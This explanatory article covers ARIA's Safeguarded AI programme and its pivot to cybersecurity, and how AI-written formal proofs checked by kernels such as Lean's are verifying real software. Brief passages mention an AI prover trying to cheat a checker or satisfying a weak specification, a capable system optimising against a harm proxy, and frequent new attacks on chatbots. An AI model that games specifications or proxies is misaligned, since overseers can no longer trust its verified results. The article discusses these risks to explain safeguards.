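ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the theory teams. Many use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how parts combine into wholes, because a model of a power grid has to join physics, software and human decisions. Mirco Giacobbe's project at the University of Birmingham develops supermartingale certificates, and Alessandro Abate's at Oxford aims to certify AI agents. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on applications.

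ARIA never set up the £18 million organisation. It stopped the selection in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that for a year each new leading model had been more capable than he expected, so he thought commercial models would soon acquire many of the skills the organisation was meant to develop. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably reject every applicant, and he agreed when the agency's technology chief suggested stopping.

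ARIA later cancelled the second phase of the physical applications too, but let the projects already under way finish. Researchers on one project had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives a more fundamental reason for this change. ARIA had meant the programme to demonstrate a safer way to provide powerful AI than a general chat service. The plan depended on the assumption that companies might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, because a gatekeeper protects the public only from systems that have to pass through it. ARIA now considers that assumption false.

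Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moves the £18 million to the toolkit and drops the original hope of building a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. She writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme will instead try to make society more resilient to AI, beginning with cybersecurity. It ends in late 2027.

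Software was a natural place to start because the need was urgent and earlier work had shown that proofs can help. Attackers can use AI to find flaws in the programs that run power grids and water systems. Between 2012 and 2017, DARPA's HACMS programme produced verified flight-control software, including some for a crewed helicopter, which expert attackers could not break. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for infrastructure that once used dedicated wires and now sends data over the internet.

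By December 2026 ARIA had committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals set eight-week sprints, with an independent team attacking each verified system. A second call, open since September, offers each further team £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

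The attacks are a sensible addition because a successful one would expose a missing assumption that no proof checker can detect. But ARIA has moved its main effort to the field where world models are easiest to write, so the programme no longer tests the boldest claim of 2024, that proofs can control what a powerful AI system does to the physical world. ARIA has not shown that claim to be false.

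### When AI finds the proofs

Until recently, the labour of finding proofs kept formal verification out of most software. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, published in SoTA Letters, Ammann gives the example of seL4, the small core of an operating system, whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to prove.

AI has changed this quickly. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, ordinary language models produced verified programs for 82% of tasks in one proof language, but only 44% and 27% in two others. In September 2026, an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in less than a week. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that companies are now applying similar techniques to software. One of them is &Truth, which Barrett co-founded.

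Nobody has to trust the AI that finds such a proof. The AI writes each step in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called a *kernel* checks that every step follows from the previous ones. The kernel rejects an invalid proof whether it results from a guess, a mistake or an attempt to cheat. A flaw in the kernel would be serious, so Ammann lists proof checkers among the software most worth verifying.

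The kernel cannot check whether the theorem is the one people needed. Earlier in 2026, researchers used AI to translate the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A program that copied every file without compressing it would satisfy the same theorem. The theorem also does not cover malicious files that the compressor never produced. A person writing a program by hand would probably notice such gaps, but an automated prover only has to satisfy the statement it is given.

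Ammann therefore expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proof search grows. Part of ARIA's toolkit is meant to help people examine them, for instance by showing unexpected cases that a specification allows. AI can also draft specifications, but Inc. Russia reports that June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, founders of the verification company Proofcraft, warn that AI-written specifications can give developers a false sense of security. The faulty formulas that a language model drafted for Soteria are a small example.

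### Where cheap proofs help

For ordinary software, most of what a proof needs is already available. The state is the contents of the computer's memory and registers, and the processor's manual describes the dynamics. Many useful rules are exact, such as "never write outside the memory set aside for this file".

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about 123 widely used open-source libraries. These libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the tests into theorems that cover every input under stated conditions and wrote the proofs, which a separate program, Rocq, checked. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines.

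The work uncovered bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. The proofs cover single-threaded programs for one family of processors, RISC-V, in a model of the Linux operating system. Many of the theorems rule out only crashes and similar faults, so an image decoder that always returned a blank picture could satisfy them.

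Google DeepMind proved richer properties of Signal's protocol, which encrypts messages in several popular apps. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that AI agents verified its core cryptography down to the machine instructions. One property is that if an attacker briefly controls a phone, messages sent before and after that period stay secret. The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). People reviewed every specification, and the agents marked 1% of the code for human inspection. As a check, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved that each bug made the code insecure.

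This is strong evidence that proofs can now reach software that people depend on, though they still hold only for the modelled computer. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. According to Inc. Russia, Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, says his firm spent millions of dollars on verification and then found further faults in its own code through testing. Wilson sells testing, but his experience fits the zlib example, because a test can reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down.

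An AI prover could help with controllers in a different way, by finding a barrier function for a drone in wind, where people have no formula, or by writing a proof like the one about aircraft motion from which Teuber and colleagues derived their rule for a network. It could also find arguments that make heavy computation unnecessary, like the observation about drag that accounted for nearly all of CLIPPER's progress on the emergency braking system. Learned certificates are a central tool in Ammann's plan because AI can do the difficult search while the checker stays small.

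Better provers would not remove every obstacle. A proof about a large network may need millions of separate cases, and a better prover helps only if a shorter proof exists. Many trained controllers are also unsafe, as the ACAS Xu collisions showed, and no prover can prove them safe. A better prover can only find the failure sooner, so that engineers can retrain the network or replace it with an ordinary program that is easier to verify.

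A prover cannot measure a road's grip either. In October 2026 the start-up Harmonic announced that its AI could verify software and chip designs. Soni reports in *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* that an American fusion laboratory said the same AI took four hours to rewrite some of the software that controls its reactor, working from a single paper and a short prompt. A proof could show that such software follows the paper's equations, but only experiments can show that the hot gas in the reactor follows them too.

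The proposal helps least with open-ended text, because a proof needs a precise statement to prove and nobody has a formal definition of harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could propose definitions and find cases where two of them conflict. That would help people see what they mean by harm, but they would still have to choose a definition. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a proxy for harm that works in normal situations can fail once a capable system optimises against it. Even with a perfect definition, the desired theorem, that a model never gives a harmful answer, is probably false of every current chatbot, given how often new attacks succeed.

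Proofs do help when a language model's output is itself a formal object. Language models wrote the millions of lines of Lean in the Signal project, and nobody had to verify those models because Lean's kernel checked their output. The same approach suits a program that comes with a proof, or a plan of tool calls like Soteria's, but not a medical answer or a letter to a grieving relative, because there is no kernel to check them.
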